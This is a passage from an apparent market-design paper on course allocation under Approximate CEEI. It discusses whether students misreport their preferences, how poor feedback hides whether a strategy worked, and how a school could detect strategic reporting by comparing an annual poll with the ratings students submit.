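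Harvard's experience shows that business students act on this kind of advice when the benefit is obvious. Under the draft, a student could see from the trial run that a course would fill up and easily understand why she should rank it higher. Approximate CEEI gives students much poorer feedback. A student who lies and gets a seat in her favourite course cannot tell whether the lie helped, because she does not know what budget or prices she would have faced otherwise. Students can therefore keep using a useless trick, and they may not notice a useful one.

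Students therefore seem likely to report strategically only a little when the possible gains are as rare as they were under contested envy-freeness, but it seems unwise to count on their ignorance when a one-sentence rule is profitable. A school could check for strategic reporting by repeating Harvard's May poll every year and comparing it with the ratings students submit. A gap in one year would prove little, since students may take less care over courses they expect to get. But if their ratings of free courses fell further below the poll each year while tastes in the poll stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that the advice was spreading.
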